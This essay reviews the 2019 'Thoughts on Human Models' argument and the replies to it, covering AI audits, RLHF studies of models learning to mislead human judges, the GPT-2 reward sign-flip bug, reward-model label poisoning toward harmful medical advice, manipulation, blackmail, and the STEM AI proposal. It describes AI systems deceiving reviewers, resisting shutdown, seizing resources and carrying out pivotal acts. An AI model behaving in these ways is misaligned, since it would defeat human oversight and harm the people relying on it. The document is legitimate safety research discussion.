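Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much approval should reassure the team. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Suppose 60% of an AI's transit designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then

P(good | approved) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 87%

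Out of 100 designs, reviewers approve 62, of which 54 are good. A second AI might be just as good at designing transit but understand the reviewers so well that they approve everything it produces. A design from this AI would have a 60% chance of being good after approval, the same as before the review.

If the second AI only partly understood its reviewers, their approval would be weaker evidence that a design was good, but it would still be some evidence. For example, if the AI could get 60% of its bad designs approved, and 90% of its good ones as before, approval would raise the chance that a design was good to 69%.

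The second AI may also be the better designer, perhaps because understanding reviewers goes along with understanding passengers. If 95% of its designs are good, the city should use it, even though the audit is worthless. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum post about tests for misaligned AI, makes the general point that fitting a system to a test can improve the result even if it makes the test useless. The odds that something is good after it passes a test equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more often good things pass than bad ones. For the first AI this is 1.5 × 4.5, or 6.75 to 1, which is about 87%, so the second AI is the better choice if more than 87% of its designs are good. At 95%, its odds are 19 × 1, or 19 to 1, because its good and bad designs pass equally often.

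But somebody has to find out that 95% of the designs are good, and reviewers who approve everything can't tell them. The team would need some other measure, such as how the trains run once the city has built the designs, and by then a bad design would already have cost a great deal. So these numbers favor the better designer only if the team has good reason to believe them.

### Selection inside the system and selection by debugging

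Leaving out human models does not make an audit perfectly independent. If the AI produces a strange design, the team will probably reject it, debug the AI and try again. After enough rounds, the team may have a version whose faults they can't see, even though it contains no model of a reviewer. Kumar and Garrabrant called this outer-loop optimisation. They contrasted it with in-loop optimisation, in which the system itself uses a model of people to search for designs it predicts they will approve.

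They considered the outer loop less worrying because it applies less pressure, and less often. A team might debug its AI twenty times, while a program could compare a million designs before showing anyone the first.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post from 2025, suggests that testing an AI after training differs from training it to pass the test in kind as well as amount. Suppose that only 10% of the ways to train an AI produce an aligned one, and that a test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers test each AI only after training and discard any that fail, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train the AI to pass the test, and passing is easy to fake, the chance probably stays near 10%.

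The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and soon finds a French speaker. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

Debugging is somewhere between the two, because engineers usually fix the faults they notice instead of discarding the AI and starting afresh. In the transit illustration, reviewers reject 38 of 100 designs, and 32 of those 38 are bad. Suppose the engineers make changes until all 38 pass, and that half of the changes to bad designs remove the fault while the other half only hide it. Then 76 of the 100 approved designs are good. This is worse than the 87% from discarding failures, but better than the 60% from an AI that reviewers always approve.

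Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the selection takes place during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained language models with human feedback, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a long story and by 18.3% for programming problems. In the transit illustration, the equivalent would be reviewers approving more than 20% of the bad designs.

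Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the experiment may explain much of this result. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, and the language model saw only the beginning, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead.

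They repeated one version of the story experiment with the full text, a newer language model and different instructions. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, compared with 50% for guessing between the two possible answers. They did not repeat the tests with human judges and still accepted that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues replied that they had included the limits on purpose, because real judges often don't have time to read a long document.

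This dispute fits a condition in Kumar and Garrabrant's original argument rather well. They expected an AI with a human model to fool people to the extent that bad designs that look good are easier to produce than good ones. When the language model couldn't see the story, a persuasive wrong answer was much easier to produce than a correct one. With the full story, it could produce a correct answer, and training for approval made its answers more accurate. The audit problem should therefore be worst for tasks near or beyond the limit of what the AI can do well, which are also the tasks people find hardest to check.

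All the models in these experiments had learned from human writing, so the results are more about the effects of training for approval than the effects of knowing about people. An AI could know a great deal about its reviewers and still choose designs purely by simulated journey times, much as Drexler's translator understands threats without making any. An audit of it would then be almost as good as if it knew nothing about them. But while an AI without that knowledge could not misuse it, the team would have to trust that training had kept this AI's knowledge from affecting its choices.

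### Risk from bugs

The audit argument applies even to a system that works as designed. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that, even with a complete theory of safe AI, the first system might differ from the plan because somebody made a coding error or misunderstood what they were doing. They therefore wanted every system that was a small mistake away from the intended one to be safe too.

A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows. If the system knows a lot about what people want, a bug can make it use that knowledge in harmful ways. Kumar and Garrabrant described how this could happen through wrongly encoded values, manipulation, and threats by others.

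"Thoughts on Human Models" illustrates wrongly encoded values with an AI that is meant to carry out one limited task but, because of a mistake, pursues some objective without limit. It argues that an abstract objective, such as solving puzzles, would be better in this case than one closely connected to what people care about. Its toy example is a sign error, a minus where there should be a plus. An AI that minimized the number of solved puzzles would be useless or dangerous, but it would not specifically aim to make people miserable.

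### A minus sign at OpenAI

A reader later pointed out in a comment on the post that this had happened. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the researchers were also training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Labellers picked the happiest of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

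Training pushed GPT-2 towards continuations with a high reward r, but penalised it for moving too far from the way it originally wrote, so that the text stayed fluent. For a passage x, the best possible result of this training gives each continuation y a probability

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here ρ is the original model's probability for y, and β is the strength of the penalty. If two continuations were equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by 2β, the trained model should produce the one with the higher reward about seven times as often as the other (e² ≈ 7.4).

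Then somebody reorganised the code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed fluent. In effect, r in the formula became −r, so the model would choose the worse continuation seven times as often. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that was going wrong.

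The incident supports the argument about wrong signs quite directly. GPT-2 produced the text the labellers most objected to because the reward model had learned to identify it. With the same sign error, AlphaZero, whose reward comes from the rules of Go, would presumably have become very good at losing the game.

It was also an easy mistake to notice once somebody looked. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, studied a similar reversal that is harder to spot. A reward model of the usual kind learns from pairs of answers by making this quantity small:

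−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Swapping the labels on a pair has the same effect as reversing the sign of the difference.

Puri and Prakash further trained two openly available reward models on 1,000 pairs with swapped labels, all from one field, either medicine or finance. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound answer recommends seeing a doctor that day, while the harmful one, which they labelled as preferred, says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

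Before this training, neither reward model preferred harmful advice in the test. Afterwards, one of them preferred it in 88% of 799 test pairs when the swapped labels were about medicine, and in 98% when they were about finance. Seven of the test's eight fields had not been in the training. The same model's score on a standard benchmark for reward models fell only from about 84% to 79%, so a developer who relied on the benchmark could easily have missed the problem.

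The same pairs had a weaker effect on the language model from which this reward model was built. The share of test pairs in which the language model favoured the harmful answer rose from 25% to at most 71%. That suggests an explicit model of approval may be easier to reverse than the implicit knowledge of people in an ordinary language model. But the reversal was incomplete, since the reward model still preferred the sound answer to most open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored. Puri and Prakash also did not train an assistant on a reversed reward model, so they did not show that the fault would spread.

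Reversing the sign of an AI's objective can be dangerous even if the AI has no model of humans. A company that makes drug discovery software set it to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours, the software had proposed one of the most potent chemical weapons known, along with many candidates that it predicted were deadlier. The company did this deliberately, but a bug could have the same effect. The software had to predict what poisons a human body, but not how people think.

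### Outcomes worse than death

A reversed sign matters most if the system is powerful enough to achieve its goal. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* makes a similar argument to Kumar and Garrabrant's, but is mainly about this case. Suppose an AI contains an exact description V of everything people value. An AI that pursues −V differs from it by only a minus sign, and would try to bring about whatever people consider worst, which may be much worse than death. With most other faulty goals, the AI would instead kill everyone by using the planet's resources for something else.

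Arbital advises against ever giving an early task-directed AI a full description of human values, especially the parts that identify fates worse than death. People labeling examples for the AI can give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If the sign of the AI's goal is then reversed, the AI can't aim for the worst cases, because it has no information about which ones they are.

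A reader noted in the comments on the entry that this protection has a drawback, because an AI that can't distinguish death from something worse will be indifferent if it ever has to choose between them. Another reader found it hard to imagine how an AI could learn what people like without learning as much about what they dislike, since preferring one thing means ranking something else below it.

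Kumar and Garrabrant made the similarly limited argument that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, whatever the overall risk of catastrophe from bugs. Leaving human models out could raise that overall risk, because an AI that knows less about what people want may do more damage by accident. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving them out raises the chance of an ordinary catastrophe from 10% to 12% but removes a 0.1% chance of something worse. This would be worthwhile only if the worse outcome were more than 20 times as bad as the ordinary one. Some people would readily agree that it is, but nobody knows the real percentages.

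### Manipulation

A system that can predict how people will react can also work out how to produce a particular reaction. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change can turn a program that models people into one that manipulates them. A good psychological model of people would also help a system break into secure computers or hide what it was doing.

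In the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a very small change turned a program that only predicted how persuasive a reply would be into a means of persuasion. A chatbot simply sent whichever reply the program scored highest. The researchers wanted persuasion, but a programmer could write the same instruction by mistake, for example by rewarding an assistant for its users' reported satisfaction.

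One commenter thought the claim about closeness sounded like magical thinking. He imagined a police data scientist building a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. He argued that nobody would tell her to stop on the grounds that her model is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

He is right about her model, which produces a number and doesn't choose anything. Making it plan a crime would take much more work. But Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about very capable general systems, many of which would already search for ways to achieve some goal. To manipulate people, such a system would need only a model of them. So how close a model of people is to manipulation depends on what else the system can do, and the argument is much weaker for a predictor that its makers keep separate, such as Drexler's model of approval.

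### Threats by others

If an AI cares about what people value, someone who wants a favour from it could threaten to hurt people unless it agrees. Kumar and Garrabrant listed this among the risks from bugs because they had in mind an AI with inadequate security. If the AI contains an accurate description of human values, a blackmailer could also use it to find the threat that would work best. Arbital makes the same point about V, a function representing human values: the outcome with the lowest V is the most effective threat.

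A commenter objected that this has nothing to do with bugs, since anyone with goals can face threats against those goals. That seems correct. An AI that cares only about puzzles can still be blackmailed, but the blackmailer would threaten to destroy puzzles. Leaving out human models therefore might not reduce the number of threats, but people would suffer less if someone carried them out.

Arbital considers whether a decoy could provide a similar benefit. The makers could tell an AI with full human values that the worst possible event is a particular meaningless string of characters appearing on paper. A blackmailer would then threaten to write the string, and an AI with the sign of its goals reversed would fill the universe with harmless paper. But the AI would probably realise that nobody would write the string if its goals didn't mention it, so it would have a reason to remove the decoy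 when it designed its successor. Arbital suggests that a decoy might last longer if the event would occasionally happen anyway, but prefers to leave the full description of human values out of the AI.

The AI could also make threats itself. The same commenter wondered whether a system could have human-level general intelligence and yet know too little about people to threaten them effectively. Even a system that knew little psychology could guess that people don't want to die, so ignorance of people would presumably rule out subtle blackmail but not crude death threats.

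### Unexpected agents

Human models might also produce something inside the AI that nobody intended to build. A detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, a risk known as mind crime, or part of the system might become an agent that pursues its own goal.

Suppose developers want to predict what a city's transport minister will do. The minister chooses the option whose consequences she likes best. Training searches many possible programs for one that predicts her well, and some of the best may also choose by comparing consequences. Kumar and Garrabrant described this as an optimisation problem over a space that contains such reasoners. The selected program might have goals that differ from both the minister's and the developers', and might predict accurately only because doing so helps it at the moment.

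They thought a system built to predict human preferences was "strictly more likely" to have such trouble, but that the increase was small. That sounds right, since other demanding tasks also reward planning. A program that has to run a factory or prove theorems could develop an internal planner without encountering a person, so a developer who removed every trace of people could not assume that the system contained no agents.

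The arguments about mind crime and unexpected agents need a stronger premise than the others, namely that modelling people tends to create something like a person, which thinks, feels or plans. The arguments about audits and bugs require only that the AI has information about people. For example, an AI that has learned that planning inspectors rarely read past page 20 could put the missing night trains on page 40, even if nothing inside it resembles a person.

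The difference affects which remedies work. Limiting an AI to an approved class of very simple models, as in the behaviorist genie, could rule out mind crime and most agents that resemble people. It would do much less to protect an audit if one of the approved models was a list of what inspectors check. An AI would learn little about a modern planning office from a detailed simulation of ancient Roman farmers, but the simulation would fully raise the question of mind crime.

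### The research they wanted

MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) presented the post as arguing that researchers should begin prioritising work that does well without human models. In the post itself, Kumar and Garrabrant made the milder case for doing more of this work alongside approaches that rely on human models. They thought the shortage was mainly in what they called engineering-focused research, which proposes an approach and the next steps for trying it out. They did not think this shortage was made up for by theoretical work such as MIRI's research on agent foundations, which studies the basic principles of reasoning and decision-making in AI.

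They listed several topics where they wanted to see more:

- AI that people can safely interrupt while it is working.
- Impact measures, which score how much an AI changes the world beyond its task, and preferably do so without referring to human opinion.
- Ways to prevent specification gaming, where an AI meets the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.
- Systems with clear formal specifications, including some kinds of tool AI.
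- Some kinds of oracle, and more secure ways to confine an AI.
- Ways to make task-focused systems useful for more things.

They acknowledged that some of these do not fit the purpose very well. An impact measure makes most sense for an AI that acts directly in the world, and such an AI will probably need to model people. The claim that this area is neglected also has partial exceptions. Drexler's 2015 plan for stripping an AI of knowledge set out its steps in order, and Armstrong and O'Rorke had tested their counterfactual oracle on a small neural network. Still, two examples are very few compared with the work on learning from human feedback.

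A commenter argued that this research was also worth supporting because its failures might be independent of those of value learning. Suppose each of three safety measures has a 60% chance of preventing a disaster, and one success is enough. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, if they fail independently, but only 60% if they always fail together. Three methods that all rely on the same model of human approval would be closer to the second case. This extends the audit argument to a developer's whole set of precautions, and it holds even for someone who expects advanced AI to model people.

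Kumar and Garrabrant proposed two courses of action. One was to make advanced AI less likely to develop human models by default, by favouring research on systems that learn in computer-generated environments over research on systems that learn from human text and video. The other was to do safety research that doesn't require human models. If somebody built a highly capable system without human models, its makers could make it safer without first teaching it about people.

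They also thought developers should decide early whether to model people, and then either do it very well or not at all. A half-learned model could be the worst choice, since an AI might understand its reviewers well enough to mislead them but not well enough to know what they need. The audit argument alone does not require such a sharp choice, because approval loses its value gradually as a system learns more about the people who give it.

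The second course depends partly on the first, because methods for making an AI safe while it stays ignorant of people are most useful if somebody builds such an AI. By September 2019 OpenAI was working in the opposite direction, training GPT-2 on human preferences. It said it wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which it believed was key to extracting information about human values.

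## The costs conceded in 2019 and the first objections

Kumar and Garrabrant thought difficulty was a plausible reason so few people worked on safe AI without human models. They described four difficulties.

One difficulty is finding something good for such a system to do. Even if its makers master a hard task that has nothing to do with people, such as proving theorems or building objects atom by atom, they still have to use that ability to bring about a better future. Giving the machine to everyone, or to a few people, does not obviously produce a world that those people would want, because the machine has no information about what they value. An atom-by-atom factory would make medicines or weapons, depending on its owner. Kumar and Garrabrant connected this to Wei Dai's worry that people themselves may not be safe when they suddenly gain new powers.

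Information about people also gets in through the task. A table of passenger numbers for a transit system contains no names or opinions, but it shows when people get up, where they work and which days they take off. Puzzles carry more of this information if somebody adapted them from a practical human problem. Rohin Shah and others had recently used such traces deliberately. A robot that finds an unbroken vase in a busy room can infer that people have been walking around it, presumably because they want it whole.

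One commenter on the post thought that almost every concept people use in practice is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Another answered that the goal was to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, not to achieve independence from people for its own sake, and that a definition under which only fundamental physics is safe must be wrong. The first commenter still worried that a strong push to reduce human modelling would produce systems that model humans less, but implicitly and in ways that are hard to understand. This is a problem for the proposal because engineers can't inspect or remove human modelling they haven't noticed.

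Another difficulty is turning a vague wish into an exact specification. Suppose a town council wants a quieter street. An AI told to minimise average noise might recommend closing the playground. If the council rules that out, it might recommend moving the bus stop half a mile away. An AI with a good model of the council would have guessed that the complaint was about lorries at night. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how to automate this step without modelling humans. If people write the specifications by hand instead, they have to compete with others whose AI has models of humans and can produce a usable plan from one sentence.

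The remaining difficulty would exist even if every task came with a perfect specification. Some jobs need abilities that developers would most easily get by copying how humans think, so modelling people might be the best way to make an AI good at those jobs. For example, a developer who wants an AI to pick promising experiments might train it on the choices of good scientists. Those choices reflect a sense of which ideas will work, but also what is fashionable and what colleagues find exciting. The AI would learn all of this together, and perhaps nobody knows how to separate the useful part.

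### Deciding early

Kumar and Garrabrant called the choice of whether to model people a "configuration bit", a yes-or-no setting that developers should probably decide early. This advice follows fairly directly from how developers build AI, since the decision affects what data a system learns from, which tasks it can take on and how anyone checks its work. A developer who changes their mind after training can't easily remove what the system has learned about people.

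The view that a partial model of humans is the worst option depends on which abilities an AI gains first. It holds if misleading inspectors takes only a few facts about them and working out what a city needs takes many more. But if a few facts were enough to avoid the worst misunderstandings, and skilled deception took far more, a small human model would be the best choice. *Thoughts on Human Models* does not settle which is closer to the truth, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

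### Shah's argument from bits

Rohin Shah replied to the post in a long comment. He did not dispute its reasoning and agreed that few people were working on AI without human models, but he disagreed with the post's main point. He thought researchers should accept that AI systems will contain human models and work out how to deal with them.

His argument starts from the very large number of things an AI could do. To get the behaviour they want, people have to rule out the rest, and each bit of information about what they want halves the number of possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has 1,048,576 possible behaviours, all equally likely at the start, and its users want exactly one of them. The number of bits they must supply is

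log₂ 1,048,576 = 20

A general rule, such as preferring plans with little impact on the world, provides a few of these bits. If it is worth 3 bits, the number of behaviours left is

2²⁰ / 2³ = 2¹⁷ = 131,072

All of these have a low impact, but only one is what the users wanted, and something else must still supply the other 17 bits needed to identify it.

Shah concluded that the most useful AI systems will be those that get the most information about what people want, interpret it correctly and behave sensibly about whatever is still uncertain. But an AI with a good idea of what people want must understand people very well, so it can model them, perhaps implicitly, and has all the problems that Kumar and Garrabrant described. An AI can avoid those problems only by having less information about what people want, which limits how well it performs in some fields. Shah compared Siri, Apple's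 voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI in the film *Her* whose user falls in love with it.

He also worried that AI systems would read too much into the bits they have. He thought an impact measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce an AI that never does anything. In the example above, such an AI would treat a 3-bit hint as the full 20 bits and choose the behaviour with the least impact, which is to do nothing. Shah was more hopeful about learning from the state of the world, as the robot does with the vase. This supplies more bits, and the robot treats them as evidence rather than as a complete answer.

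However, the bits that specify a goal don't always contain information about people. The rules of Go pick out one objective from an enormous number of possible ones, and AlphaZero learned almost nothing about anybody from them. Similarly, an engineer's order for a pipe would not help an AI flatter the engineer, even though giving the length, width and pressure rating, each as one of 1,000 possible values, supplies about 30 bits (3 × log₂ 1,000).

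The number of bits users must supply also depends on how likely the AI already is to behave as they want. If the chance is 1 in 8, they need to supply only 3 more bits. An AI that has learned a lot of engineering might often start with a chance like this, since physics rules out most bad designs for a pipe.

Shah's argument is much stronger when nobody can write down the missing information in advance, so the AI has to guess what people would want. Another commenter pointed out that transit design is unusually easy in this respect. Reliability and travel time capture much of what makes a transit system good, and neither refers to anyone's opinion, but nobody has a similarly short list for human values in general.

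### When the research would matter

Shah thought it was probably possible to build AI without human models, but that such an AI would not be very useful, so people would use other techniques. Research on it would therefore matter only if people waited to build the most useful AI until somebody had solved the problems with human models, and he saw two ways this could happen.

The first is strong coordination across the whole world. Shah guessed that Kumar and Garrabrant were not thinking of this case, and that other people would be pessimistic about it. The second is for one developer, or a group with shared aims, to suddenly get far ahead of everyone else and then use its AI for a pivotal act, an action that ends the danger from other AI projects. After that, it could do without the most useful systems and prevent them from having human models.

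Shah then argued that this developer would have no competitors after the pivotal act, so it could take its time over safety. The hard part would be getting a well-meaning developer into that position, and current technical work on avoiding human models would not help much with that. Such work might help convince developers that a safe path exists, but Shah thought this aim would call for quite different research.

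The research would therefore have to matter before the pivotal act, when the AI and its users are trying, in Shah's words, to "take over the world". An AI without a human model would have to help with this without being able to consider how society would respond to its actions. If the plan were to disable every large data centre except the developer's own, the AI could design machines to do it, but its users would have to predict whether governments would negotiate, retaliate or rebuild underground.

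This seems to limit the developer to plans that people think of themselves, with the AI providing some narrow "superpower" such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he admitted he was relying only on intuition. The safety measures would also have to be loose enough to permit a pivotal act, which is a problem for impact measures because they are meant to stop an AI from changing the world very much.

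If the real reason for the research was that every other approach looked even more hopeless, Shah wanted the post to say so. Otherwise, he thought, people who want to avoid human models would do better to work out how to bring about a future in which they can.

Another commenter was more optimistic about the pivotal act, because the AI might not need to have a particular effect on people. It could provide its owners with a technology that gives them time to think, as in Arbital's plan to copy fifty researchers. The owners would still have to predict how the rest of the world would react, but political advisers already make such predictions, and the owners could look for a plan that relies on them as little as possible. It is unclear whether any such plan would be powerful enough to count as pivotal.

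Shah's argument is about what the most useful AI systems will be like, and it seems less convincing for particular jobs. A company could design pipes with an AI that has no human model while its other systems talk to customers. Other developers would still pose a danger, but people could trust their own checks of the pipes more, and the company would lose very little.

### Safety rules that depend on what people want

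Shah thought the safety methods that Kumar and Garrabrant had listed, such as impact measures and confinement, seem to avoid human models only because they aim at safety and leave out usefulness. Confining an AI doesn't require a model of humans, but anyone who wants useful work from it has to tell it what they want. He thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, though he expected their usefulness to be limited.

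Stuart Armstrong, who had designed the counterfactual oracle, argued that most of these methods need some information about human preferences even to be safe. In *simplified preferences needed simplified preferences*, he imagined scientists who announce a low-impact AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the scientists can't remember which.

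Whether an AI's effects are large depends on what one measures, even if the AI has a button for nuclear war and so seems obviously high-impact. A utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. Armstrong described one that gives +100 if there is no yellow light in the room during a certain hour and an enormous negative number if there is. By this measure, starting a nuclear war is more cautious than turning on the yellow light. Armstrong agreed that this is a very stupid utility function. But an AI that had to be low-impact according to every possible utility function would have to satisfy this one too, so its makers have to specify which ones are reasonable.

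Physics does not determine which effects an impact measure should count. Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, and its consequences spread at the speed of light. One paper on impact measures tested whether an AI would avoid breaking vases. Armstrong asked why the AI should protect the vases and not the convection currents in the air of the room. The reason is that people care about vases, so a designer who counts only the vases has already used a human preference, perhaps without noticing.

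He thought the same problem affects corrigibility and some versions of oracles and tool AI, because their designers must also draw a line between safe and dangerous behaviour. But he considered drawing that line strictly easier than describing everything people value. People disagree enormously about morality, while almost everyone would accept that a low-impact AI should not smash vases needlessly and can ignore air currents.

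One reader objected that Armstrong's examples resemble "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works in every logically possible case. The reader said that researchers who study programming languages face such theorems all the time and still get decent results in most cases that come up. Similarly, the reader argued, an AI that had learned sensible concepts probably would not regard hatred of yellow lights as a reasonable aim. The reader agreed with Armstrong only if the goal was a less than one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the first try. Armstrong replied that he thought it was necessary to say what counts as reasonable. His many failures had led him to believe that this was much harder than the rest of the problem.

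Another reader thought he had framed the argument wrongly, because an impact measure can track changes in what an AI can achieve rather than in how good the outcome is. A nuclear war would destroy the means to pursue most goals, but a yellow light would not. This helps, although someone still has to decide which goals to count.

Armstrong's argument casts doubt on whether a safety method can work without any information about human preferences. It weakens Kumar and Garrabrant's case less, because that case is mainly about systems that know a lot about people. The rule about vases and air currents fits in one sentence and contains only a few of Shah's bits. Knowing the rule would not make an AI any better at convincing an inspector that a broken vase was whole.

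### Replies to the objections

Kumar and Garrabrant had only asked for more work without human models alongside existing approaches, and they accepted that other considerations might favour promoting human models despite the risks. Shah agreed that work without human models was neglected, so their disagreement was mostly about how likely it was to be useful.

A commenter who defended the post argued that the approach would be useful early on. The first developers of very capable AI will have little time and little experience with such systems, so they should be given the easiest possible version of the problem. Their AI would have to compete with people in fields such as software engineering and theoretical physics, but not in everything. If they could restrict it to approved subjects, and check that it was thinking about nothing else, they could avoid many of the problems with manipulation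 and deception. The commenter acknowledged that nobody knew how to define such a restriction precisely, or how to align an advanced AI for even much more modest tasks.

This is a good reason for the first developers to want the research. It does not fully answer Shah, because a developer who is short of time probably has competitors close behind who may not accept the same restriction.

Another commenter suggested a way to keep human models and make them safer, which is closer to what Shah wanted. Suppose an AI learns from transit designs that reviewers have marked as good or bad. Many rules would fit those marks fairly well, and one might describe what reviewers approve of while another describes what the city wants. The AI could look for a design that is acceptable under every rule that fits reasonably well, or search with half of the rules and test the result with the other half. This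 could work even if none of the rules matched the city's true preferences, as long as at least one rule rejected each design that those preferences would reject.

The weak point is that the marks themselves may make the right rule look wrong. Suppose reviewers mark 100 designs and overlook the same kind of fault in five of them. A rule that describes approval predicts all 100 marks, while a rule that describes what the city wants predicts only 95. If the AI assumes that each mark has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the marks favour the approval rule by a factor of

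(0.95 / 0.05)⁵ = 19⁵ ≈ 2.5 million

The AI would then almost certainly discard the rule it most needed to keep. It could correct for this if it knew that reviewers tend to miss the same things, but that would require a better model of the reviewers. The commenter recognised part of this problem and asked for plausible examples of how approval and real preferences could differ, so that researchers could choose a realistic model of the errors.

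### Reception

A moderator of the forum LessWrong added the post to the site's curated selection, praising its careful reasoning and clear framework. The moderator was especially pleased that the post identified practical research without human models as highly neglected.

*Thoughts on Human Models* did much worse when LessWrong users voted on the best posts of 2019. The results, published in February 2021, covered 88 voters and 116 posts. Among the 61 voters with the highest standing on the site, the post tied for 76th place. Shah's summary of Drexler's work on AI services came 22nd. The opening post of a series on how trained systems can develop goals of their own, which Garrabrant co-wrote, came second.

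A colleague of Garrabrant's was surprised, and considered the post one of the five or so most important on AI safety that the site had published in five years. Garrabrant was sad about the result but not surprised. He had been promoting the idea at conferences for a few years, and he thought it had failed to catch on mainly because he had no workable alternative to offer. He then sketched a concrete plan that involved turning Jupiter into a computer, but he doubted that such an unrealistic plan would help.

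Some voters said they skipped many posts about alignment because they did not feel able to judge them. That could have lowered the post's total, but one reader found that ranking posts by their average vote gave almost the same order. The vote suggests that the idea had not persuaded many people, though it is weak evidence about whether the arguments were right. Even so, about 30 later posts had linked to *Thoughts on Human Models* by October 2023, although a few of these were newsletters or event notices.

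Two reviewers were glad that the post had drawn attention to a neglected approach, and one of them called it solid but "not flashy or mind-blowing". Shah stood by his original comment. If the post were rewritten, he wanted it to include "deployment scenarios", descriptions of how people would use an advanced AI without human models and why the future would then go well. His original comment had discussed two possibilities, a pivotal act by one developer and coordination by the whole world. In the review he again knew of only two examples, was not sure that anyone endorsed either as a plan, and had serious qualms about both.

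## AI for science only, and the argument from oversight, 2020 to 2021

Kumar and Garrabrant had asked for more work on AI without human models, but they had not proposed a particular system. The following year, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared eleven proposals that use machine learning in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). One of them, STEM AI, relies on the system not modeling humans at all for safety.

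Developers would train a STEM AI purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure that the model reasons only about those subjects. Drexler had wanted to control what each narrow specialist system learns. A STEM AI could cover many sciences at once, and its developers would monitor its reasoning as well as what it learns.

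Hubinger expected such a system to be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour. He referred readers to Kumar and Garrabrant for the full argument and concentrated on whether the plan could work.

### Four tests for STEM AI

Hubinger asked four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the training goal, would people be happy with that model?
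- Inner alignment: will training actually produce a model that pursues this goal?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a model this way without losing the whole lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI for?

The two questions about competitiveness cover how expensive the system is to get and the limits of what it can do. Hubinger included them because a plan to do nothing would be quite safe but wouldn't reduce the danger from anyone else's AI.

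STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. Hubinger considered what a STEM AI would be like if it performed perfectly. Almost any hard problem is easier to solve with more computers and electricity, and harder if somebody switches the solver off. A perfect solver of physics problems would therefore have reasons to take resources from people and resist their control, even though nobody had trained it to.

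Rohin Shah, commenting in a newsletter on alignment research, doubted that perfect performance was the right test. The behaviour that maximises a real training score can be bizarre in ways that may never matter. Arguably, the best policy for any such score is to tamper with the computer that records it. Nearly every AI would fail by that standard, so the result is little evidence about STEM AI in particular.

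The usual hope for inner alignment is that a model will fully adopt its training goal, whereas the hope for STEM AI is almost the reverse, that a model will become good at chemistry without ever considering the world outside chemistry. Hubinger was unsure how to achieve this. A rule against thinking outside the sandbox isn't quite enough, because a model that obeys it could still create another model that doesn't. For example, it might write a search program to speed up its calculations, and that program might start to take into account who controls the electricity.

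Hubinger thought developers could try to prevent any part of the model from becoming an optimiser, something that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Alternatively, they could allow only myopic optimisers, which choose each output by a fixed standard and not for its later consequences. He hoped either condition would be easier to enforce without human models, because modelling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become an agent itself. Kumar and Garrabrant had made the same point in 2019 but thought the effect was small.

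Preventing optimisation altogether looks very hard for an engineering system. Hubinger explained why when discussing a related proposal, microscope AI, in which people train a model only to predict data and then study what it has learned. A model that can answer questions about which action would be best probably has to do some optimising to find the answer. Much of engineering consists of such questions, such as which alloy is lightest for a given strength. Myopia is therefore the more promising option for STEM AI, if anyone can find a way to check for it.

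Hubinger was fairly noncommittal about ease of training, which depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. By 2020 machine learning had made real progress on proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold, but he did not know whether the same methods would work on much harder problems.

He thought that restricting the system to science could massively limit its usefulness, but that the gains from science alone might be larger than those from any other kind of advanced AI. Cures for major diseases would be very valuable, even if the system couldn't do everyday tasks such as answering email. They might also give its owners enough of an advantage to fund careful work on other kinds of AI.

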